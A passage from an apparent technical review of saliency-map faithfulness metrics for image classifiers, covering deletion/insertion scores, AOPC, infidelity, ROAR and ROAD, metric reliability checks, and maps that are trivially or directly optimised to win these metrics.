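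The results for adversarial training are mostly the opposite. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with $\ell_2$ attacks and ten with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Nine of the $\ell_2$ models and five of the $\ell_\infty$ models had a larger background gap than the standard models. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of one strongly trained $\ell_2$ model by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart. On Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto matching or mismatched scenery, all the $\ell_2$ models and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy from a mismatch than the standard model.

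Robust models are less accurate to begin with, which could distort such comparisons, so the researchers also divided each model's accuracy on other test sets by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. This ratio was roughly the same for all the models on ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and similar corruptions, which affect object and background equally. It was lower for the robust models on ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects in unusual places and positions. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation as well as the background, so this result is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the swaps are.

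Their theory uses the same dual norms that explain sparsity to explain why $\ell_2$ training should have the stronger effect. Suppose a linear model can use an object feature and a background feature that nearly always have the same value. It makes almost the same predictions whether it puts all the weight on the object, $(1, 0)$, or splits it equally, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The worst damage an $\ell_2$ adversary can do is $\epsilon$ in the first case and about $0.71\epsilon$ in the second, because it has to divide a perturbation of fixed size between two features. The model therefore gains robustness by using the background. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can alter both features by the full $\epsilon$, so the worst damage is $\epsilon$ either way, and the model favours the object feature because it predicts the label better. But even $\ell_\infty$ training can favour a background feature that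 varies on a larger scale. If the scale is three times as large, a third of the weight has the same effect on the output, and the adversary does only a third of the damage.

They confirmed with a small experiment that a cue unrelated to the object can increase robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained networks on them in the standard way. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test pictures with the same pattern of tints. A faithful map for such a network should give weight to pixels all over the picture.

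The case against the defender is therefore fairly strong for $\ell_2$ training and mixed for $\ell_\infty$ training, which produces the sparse maps. In a further test that added noise to the relevant regions of images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, $\ell_2$ training reduced the models' relative sensitivity to those regions, but $\ell_\infty$ training did not. Anyone defending the maps of a particular robust model should run the background swaps on that model and its standard counterpart, and check whether the difference between their maps matches the difference in their behaviour.

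A narrower version of the claim is that a robust model may rely on an object's outline where a standard model relies on its texture. Neither background swaps nor localisation scores can test this, because the outline and texture lie inside the same box. One would have to change them separately, for instance by filling a cat's silhouette with elephant skin, and see whether each model's prediction matches the outline or the texture.

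## How deletion and insertion tests score a saliency map

Removal tests, such as the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues, use a saliency map to choose which parts of an image to alter. If the model relies on the top-ranked parts, removing them should quickly lower its confidence. Background swaps and added noise instead alter regions that people chose, so they provide information about the model but don't test a particular saliency map.

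### The procedure

To compute a deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues sort the pixels from highest to lowest saliency. They set the first $N$ pixels to zero, run the model on the altered image, and repeat with the next $N$ until the image is blank. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives

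$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P_c(x^{(k-1)}) + P_c(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

The class $c$ stays fixed, even if the model's top prediction changes along the way. A lower deletion score counts as better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again from the highest-ranked down. For this test, a higher area under the curve counts as better.

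As a small constructed example, take an image with four patches, A to D, and two maps that rank them in opposite orders. The model's confidence falls as follows:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking (A, B, C, D) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Poor ranking (D, C, B, A) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.525 |

For the good ranking, the average confidences over the four steps are 0.60, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.27. If restoration starts from the same blank image, a map's insertion score equals the deletion score of the reversed map, and the same numbers therefore give the insertion scores. Restoring A, B, C and D in turn raises the confidence from 0 to 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so the good ranking has an insertion score of 0.525 and the poor one 0.27.

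The two scores still measure different things. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as testing whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the prediction, and insertion as testing whether they are sufficient. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the model is 90% confident in "dog" as long as either is visible. Either dog is sufficient for the prediction, so neither is necessary. A map that ranks one dog first and the other last will have a good insertion score and a poor deletion score.

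Such disagreements also occur with real maps. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) shows four maps of the same image and network, of which Guided Integrated Gradients scores best on deletion and Blur Integrated Gradients scores best on insertion. Both methods are variants of Integrated Gradients that follow a different path to the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a more systematic trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet images, where sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. This trade-off could affect comparisons with robust models, since $\ell_\infty$ training makes gradient maps sparser.

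### The choices inside a removal test

The tester must decide how to turn a map into a ranking. Some methods give negative scores to parts that count against the class, and removing those parts can raise the model's confidence. A plain gradient map shows only the size of each pixel's gradient, so a ranking based on it can mix evidence for the class with evidence against it. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the tester also needs an arbitrary rule for ordering the pixels within each region.

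The replacement value matters even more. Petsiuk and colleagues considered constant colours, blurring and cropping, and warned that any of them can add false evidence. For example, if the pixels restored to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion because it avoids sharp edges, and noted that it gives higher scores for all methods. For deletion they chose a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They say deletion aims "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is not quite the same as finding the evidence it normally uses.

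Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They removed regions from photographs of scenes using four different replacements but the same attribution method, so the quality of the maps did not vary. As the most relevant regions disappeared, the network's output hardly fell with blurring and fell only gradually with the average colour. It fell much more steeply with random colours, whether drawn uniformly or matched to the statistics of natural images.

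The step size also affects the score. Nourelahi and colleagues removed 448 pixels at a time, which takes 112 steps for a 224×224 image. In the four-patch example, removing two patches at a time changes the deletion scores from 0.27 and 0.525 to 0.30 and 0.50, because the order within each pair no longer affects the score. Larger steps require less computation, but the score then reflects less of the ranking.

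Stopping early can change which map scores better. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) removed pixels one at a time from an image of a handwritten zero, following the ranking from either Integrated Gradients or occlusion. Their occlusion method scores each pixel by how much the output changes when only that pixel is set to zero. The output fell faster at first with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had fallen further with Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of single pixels, and Integrated Gradients better describes their combined effect.

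Finally, the tester has to choose which output to record. Petsiuk and colleagues recorded confidence, while Samek and colleagues used the logit when they compared replacements. Other tasks need different outputs, and for object detectors, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces confidence with the similarity between the model's detections on the altered image and the original detection.

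### Area over the perturbation curve

Before Petsiuk and colleagues, Samek and colleagues had already summarised removal curves by the area above them. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in output over the first $L$ removals:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big)\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over images, and MoRF stands for "most relevant first". A higher AOPC is better. In the four-patch example, the good ranking produces drops of 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80, so its AOPC is 0.504, compared with 0.30 for the poor ranking.

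*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the area of the score drop is equivalent to the deletion score. If both use the same images and the same weights for each step, the average drop is the starting output minus the deletion score. With trapezoid weights, the good ranking's average drop is therefore 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53. For one model and one image, the starting output is constant, so the two measures rank maps identically. Two models usually have different starting outputs, so the measures can disagree about which model has the better maps.

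Samek and colleagues also removed regions in the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF). If the map is good, the output should stay high for most of this process and collapse near the end. The average gap between the two curves is the area between perturbation curves:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big)\right\rangle$$

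In the example, the good ranking's LeRF curve is the poor ranking's row in the table, which gives the good ranking an ABPC of 0.204. A replacement that ruins the image wherever it is applied lowers both curves, so it does not produce a large gap between them. A steep MoRF curve alone cannot rule out such a replacement.

In their main experiment, Samek and colleagues divided images into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions with random colours, which altered 15.7% of each image. They stopped at 100 because they weren't interested in the order of the irrelevant regions. They repeated the random replacement ten times, used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and compared every method with a random baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on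 all three datasets.

Plain gradient maps scored worse than a random order on one dataset of scenes. With the same network, they at first scored better than random on another dataset, whose images had been used to train the network. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients were less informative on the first dataset because its images lay outside the range of inputs the network had learned to handle. Without the random baseline, the gradient maps' AOPC on that dataset would have looked like a modest success, since removing any 100 regions lowers the output somewhat.

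### Infidelity and Sensitivity-n

Deletion, insertion and AOPC scores depend only on how a map ranks the parts of an image, not on how much more important it rates one part than another. Suppose two maps give the four patches scores of (0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08) and (0.74, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01). Both rank the patches A, B, C, D, so both have a deletion score of 0.27. But someone reading the second map would conclude that almost nothing matters except A, even though the model's confidence is still 0.40 when only A is removed.

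Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the scores themselves. Let $I$ be a random perturbation, which the tester subtracts from the input, and $\phi$ the map. The map predicts that the output will fall by $I \cdot \phi$, and infidelity is the expected squared gap between this prediction and the fall that actually occurs:

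$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. In the four-patch example, a patch is coded as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is removed, so the predicted fall is the total score of the removed patches. The perturbations are the four removals in the good order, all equally likely. The observed falls are 0.40, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80. The first map predicts all four exactly and has an infidelity of 0. The second predicts 0.74, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.80 and has an infidelity of about 0.037.

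Which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues proved that for tiny changes to one pixel at a time, the best map approaches the plain gradient. If the only perturbation replaces the whole image with a baseline, a map has zero infidelity when its scores, each multiplied by the change in its pixel, sum to the change in the model's output (completeness). Other perturbations make occlusion maps or Shapley values optimal. Low infidelity therefore shows that a map predicts the model's response to the chosen perturbations, but the tester must argue separately that those perturbations are the relevant ones.

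For images, they preferred to remove whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while the neighbouring pixels remain. With squares on ImageNet, infidelity was 0.04 for a map they had computed to minimise it, 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for the gradient multiplied by the input. They point out that the first map's lowest score is expected, given how they computed it.

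Maps from different methods may also have different units, so Yeh and colleagues multiplied each map by the best constant before scoring it. Write $p$ for the predicted fall and $\Delta$ for the observed one. Minimising over the constant $a$ gives

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(a p - \Delta)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\Delta]^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}\right)$$

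The bracket measures how well the predictions line up with the observed changes. The factor in front is the average squared change in the model's output, which doesn't depend on the map.

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, is closely related but uses correlation in practice. A map satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ input parts, the scores add up to the fall in output when those parts become zero:

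$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f\big(x_{[S = 0]}\big) \quad \text{for all } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

When $n$ covers the whole input, Sensitivity-$n$ is completeness with a blank baseline. The first map in the example satisfies completeness, since its scores add up to 0.80. It fails Sensitivity-1, because D's score is 0.08 but removing D alone lowers the confidence by 0.10. Removing D after the other three lowers the confidence by 0.08, so no single score for D can match both drops. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

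They therefore measured how closely a map satisfies it. For each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ parts and computed the Pearson correlation between the total scores and the falls in output, then averaged over about a thousand inputs. The correlation for occlusion maps was highest at $n = 1$ and declined as the sets grew. But for a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations for almost every $n$. The same methods did better here because the network was close to linear, which made its behaviour easier to summarise with one number per word.

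### Rankings, magnitudes and current use

| Measure | Information it takes from the map | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | Order only | Lower |
| Insertion score | Order only | Higher |
| AOPC and ABPC | Order only | Higher |
| Infidelity | Scores | Lower |
| Sensitivity-n correlation | Scores, apart from a common positive scale and offset | Higher |

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which three reasonable measures choose three different winners. A model with four input features has an output of 20 when all are present. Besides infidelity for removing one feature at a time, they used one-step versions of deletion and insertion, which remove or keep only the two highest-scoring features:

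| Map's scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output without the top two (lower is better) | Output with only the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 5 | 7 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 1 | 6 |

The first map predicts the effect of removing each feature perfectly, yet it comes last on both of the other measures. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Each measure tests a different claim that someone might read into a map, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that none is simply a noisier version of another. Which claim matters depends on the map's intended use. The first map is clearly the best for an engineer who wants to know what would happen if one feature were missing.

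Deletion and insertion remain common measures, and some researchers now optimise them directly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce saliency maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation during training. They report that their method consistently improves on earlier ones, particularly for vision transformers, and that its maps follow object outlines more closely.

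A good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when it was also the training target. A low deletion score requires only a removal order that makes confidence collapse, and such an order might exploit the model's reaction to odd patterns of missing pixels. Schinagl and colleagues trained on the order of regions instead of single pixels partly to reduce such shortcuts, but success on a test their maps weren't trained to pass would be stronger evidence of faithfulness.

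### Assumptions behind the scores

These measures support conclusions about faithfulness only under several assumptions. One is that the parts of an input act separately, so each has its own importance. Nourelahi and colleagues state this for deletion and insertion as the assumption that every pixel is an independent variable. This assumption fails for the two dogs, because the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there. The curve still correctly records how the model's output changes, but we can't infer each dog's importance from it.

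The tests also assume that the replacement value represents absence. A black replacement causes the same problem as a black baseline in Integrated Gradients. Deleting a black ball changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks the ball first gets a curve that starts flat. A replacement value of zero is black for Nieradzik and colleagues but grey for Nourelahi and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing the missing parts with reference values from averaging over their possible values, given the parts that remain. These two definitions of absence agree in general only if the parts are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

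The tests also require the model's output on the altered images to be meaningful. A half-deleted photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and this distribution shift can change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

Lastly, averaging assumes that the scores are comparable. The model's confidence can fall much further on an image where it starts at 0.99 than on one where it starts at 0.30, so the first image can affect the average more. Two attribution methods share these starting confidences when they are tested on the same model and images, but not when the models differ. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as they trained a network on CIFAR-10, and suggested that better networks produce more meaningful maps. But AOPC could also rise because a trained network's output can fall further.

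Petsiuk and colleagues' own results show how hard it is to compare scores from different networks. They tested four attribution methods on ResNet-50 and VGG16, and wrote that the scores were better for ResNet-50 because it is the better classifier. RISE's insertion score was better on ResNet-50 (0.727, against 0.666 on VGG16), but its deletion score, where lower is better, was worse (0.108 against 0.098). The other three methods showed the same pattern. Higher confidence throughout the test would raise both scores on ResNet-50, even if the maps for the two networks were equally faithful.

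## Why removing pixels gives unreliable scores for any model

Removing pixels can lower a classifier's confidence because evidence is missing or because the altered image differs from the training images. The deletion curve can look the same in both cases.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs was 76.7% accurate on intact test images but only 0.5% accurate on altered ones. A new network with the same architecture, trained on altered photographs, reached 63.5% on altered test images. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most images, but the original network could not use it. The original network may have relied on fine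 texture that random removal destroys. Even so, its accuracy collapsed when pixels were chosen without any information about the network, so a steep drop in accuracy alone is poor evidence that a saliency map is correct.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is a better score for the map because it suggests the map found the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three datasets, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination.

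Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

However, ROAR retrains networks on the altered images and scores a map by their accuracy, although the map describes only the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy doesn't drop. For example, a faithful map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them marks the snow. But once the snow is gone from the training images, a new network can learn to tell the animals apart by their heads. Its accuracy may barely fall, so the faithful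 map gets a poor score.

The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has a similar problem. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

and the label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label, while the noise $\eta$ affects all 16. The researchers fitted a least-squares model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held steady until the informative features began to go, at 75%. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly favoured a bad ranking.

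But the fitted model does rely on the uninformative features. If $\varepsilon$ is independent for each feature, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2 + 0.01}\, d,$$

which is generally non-zero even where $a$ is zero. The model uses the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing them brings the noise back, so the fall in accuracy without retraining was genuine evidence about the fitted model. ROAR correctly found where the information about the label was, but that isn't the same as finding what this model relied on.

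ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. With half the pixels gone, retrained networks were 71.0% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% accurate if they formed a single rectangle. Neither method used any information about a model. A network can largely infer an isolated missing pixel from the pixels around it, but it can't infer a bird's head when the rectangle removes all of it.

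Blurring a map may therefore improve its score by causing larger connected areas to be removed, even though the filter uses only the finished map and so can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal rates. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, although many differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's. The same bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, both of which tended to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed.

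### Filling the gaps less visibly

Filling the removed area with a constant colour also leaves its outline in the image. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch where the object was. A retrained network can use the patch's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

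Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described this leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The test is meant to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information in the surviving pixels, but the mask's shape also carries information, $I(C;M)$. If a network can recognise every filled pixel by its colour, it can recover the mask from the altered image, so $I(C;M \mid x')$ is zero and the shape's information counts in full towards the score. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images.

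Their alternative, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations share unknowns, so the tester solves them together. Adding a little random noise then makes the filled pixels harder to detect.

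This fill made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. With a constant fill, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. For example, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, the correlation was about 0.6. Retraining also mattered much less, since rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other. They therefore dropped retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Its scores again came from the original network, and evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

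ROAD still has the bias towards blurred maps. Song and colleagues found that applying a Gaussian blur to the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Interpolation probably contributes to this, because it restores scattered pixels almost exactly but fills a large gap with a smooth patch. Agreement between removal orders doesn't rule out this bias, since both orders can share it.

### Models that tolerate missing parts

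Another approach is to use a model that can process an image with parts missing. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, which exchange information through attention. Attention masking blocks chosen patches from this exchange, so the tester needs no replacement colour. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recommends this method for transformers. It doesn't work for convolutional networks, and it can't test detail smaller than a patch. A transformer trained only on complete images may also respond oddly when patches are missing. Training a classifier on partly masked images would make the masks familiar, but it would also produce a different classifier, so this helps only if people intend to use the new one.

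Some tests for language models keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its score in the saliency map, and measure how much the model's predictions for the next word change. These "soft" tests avoid a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant words. But a map with higher scores overall keeps more words, a problem that Huang and Chan (2026) identify and address in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. On film reviews, a map of random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient-based maps kept about 20. The random map scored 0.132 for how well the kept words preserved the prediction, and no established method scored above 0.089.

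Huang and Chan raise the scores in each map to a power chosen so that every map has the same average. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 keep 53% of the words on average. Their square roots, 0.5 and 0.9, keep 70% and rank the words in the same order. After this correction, the random map had the lowest average score for preserving the prediction on both language models tested. In the companion test, which removes the important words, the random map still beat three established methods on one of the models. The corrected tests still blank out words in a way that natural text never does. Maps that keep the same number of words can also keep different amounts of information, just as a scattered half of a bird photograph contains a different amount from a solid half.

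### Consistency across images, replacements and metrics

Without ground truth, we can't check directly whether a metric measures faithfulness, but we can check whether it gives consistent results, which it must do to be of much use. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested consistency for a single network trained on CIFAR-10, using four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. They computed AOPC on all 10,000 test images, replacing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

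Which saliency method ranked first depended on what replaced the removed pixels. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, ranked first with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best and the gradient multiplied by the input ranked last.

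Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for this reversal. First, an edge detector ranks flat areas lowest, and replacing plain sky with the average colour removes little that the network could use. Second, SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input give some pixels negative scores, and the test removes those pixels first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where it was at most 80% confident, both methods did better than random.

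They also measured whether different images lead to the same ranking of methods. Psychologists call this inter-rater reliability when several people score the same tests, and here each image plays the part of a rater. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose method A scores better than method B on 80% of a large set of images. Two images drawn at random disagree about the winner with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If each image chose its winner by a coin toss, they would disagree half the time. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.32/0.5 = 0.36$.

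The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with random colours, no alpha exceeded 0.13 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. This unreliability affects scores for individual images more than averages. In the example, method A is clearly better on average, but trusting its map over B's for a single photograph would be wrong one time in five. The best method may also truly differ between images, which would lower alpha even for a perfect metric.

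Different metrics also agreed poorly. Tomsett and colleagues compared AOPC with a test that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency with the resulting fall in confidence. For each attribution method, they checked whether the two metrics gave high scores to the same images. The rank correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. They also compared AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first and AOPC with the least relevant removed first, and found correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. A high score is good in the first order and bad in the second, so the correlations should have been negative if the two versions agreed. A likely explanation is that the network loses confidence easily on some images whichever pixels are removed, so both scores partly measure how fragile each prediction is.

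The researchers present this only as an illustration from one network. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran a broader test in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, with 14 metrics, two datasets and two network architectures. They compared nine real attribution methods with three dummy maps: random scores, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies badly. Deletion even gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50.

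Distribution shift could explain that result, because a random map scatters black dots over the whole image, and a network that wasn't trained on such dots may lose confidence quickly. ROAR retrains the networks, which learn to handle the dots, so scattered removal scores poorly. Whether speckled or compact maps score better can therefore depend on whether the network is retrained. Stassin and colleagues suggest using faithfulness metrics mainly to compare methods whose maps look alike.

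They also varied the replacement colour and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau sometimes fell below 0.2 when the test deleted pixels one by one, but stayed above 0.85 when it removed square patches. Removing patches seems to make the ranking depend less on the colour, but it also makes the test less detailed.

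*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) turns such checks into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. It slightly disturbs a metric's inputs, which should hardly change the scores, and then randomises an input, which should change them considerably. A metric that fails either check is unreliable. Passing both is weaker evidence that a metric is reliable, since it could pass and still measure how blurred a map is.

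### Scores that a useless map can win

Some metrics have such simple flaws that one can beat them on purpose. Average Drop multiplies the image by the saliency map, so that low-scoring parts go dark, and measures the percentage fall in confidence. If $y$ is the original confidence and $o$ the confidence on the darkened image, the drop is

$$100 \times \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}.$$

A smaller drop counts as better. Average Increase is the percentage of images on which the confidence rises instead.

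Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, constructed a map called Fake-CAM, which scores every pixel 1 except the one in the top left corner, which scores 0. Multiplying by this map barely changes the image. They compared it with real methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The results for the VGG-16 network include Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients:

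| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks tested and the best Average Increase on four. It did poorly on deletion, because that test requires an order in which to remove pixels and Fake-CAM provides almost none. But on VGG-16 it beat Grad-CAM on insertion, even though nearly all its pixels are tied and their order is therefore arbitrary.

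Poppi and colleagues proposed ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities. One is based on Average Drop, another is higher for maps with a small total score, and the last measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the darkened image. Fake-CAM's ADCC is close to zero because its total score is as large as possible. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that a trivial map can get a high ADCC too, and proposes another replacement. ADCC also penalises faithful maps for models that rely on the whole scene, because those maps have to be large.

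### Optimising the curves directly

Deletion and insertion are harder to win with a trivial map, but a network can learn to do well on them. Schinagl and colleagues trained one for this purpose, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, developed a different way to do it. Let $x_k(a)$ be the image with only the $k$ top-ranked of its $d$ pixels kept, according to the map $a$. The area under the insertion curve is

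$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} P_c\big(x_k(a)\big).$$

This is the average confidence over all values of $k$, so one can estimate it by drawing a few values at random. Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce the map while the classifier stays fixed. At each step it keeps the top $k$ pixels for a random $k$, fills the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's confidence in its original prediction.

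On 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. On one classifier, it beat RISE whether the removed pixels were filled with noise (0.429 to 0.266), black (0.466 to 0.267) or blur (0.261 to 0.198). However, Ra-NEM had been trained with the same three kinds of fill, so these were not independent tests.

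Møller and colleagues argue that if the area under these curves is what people want from a saliency map, then optimising it is a principled way to make one. The conclusion follows from that premise. A regression line is also fitted by minimising the squared error used to grade it, and nobody objects to that. If "important" means "ranked high in the order that best preserves the model's confidence", then the optimised map is by definition the closest to correct, and the other methods only approximate it.

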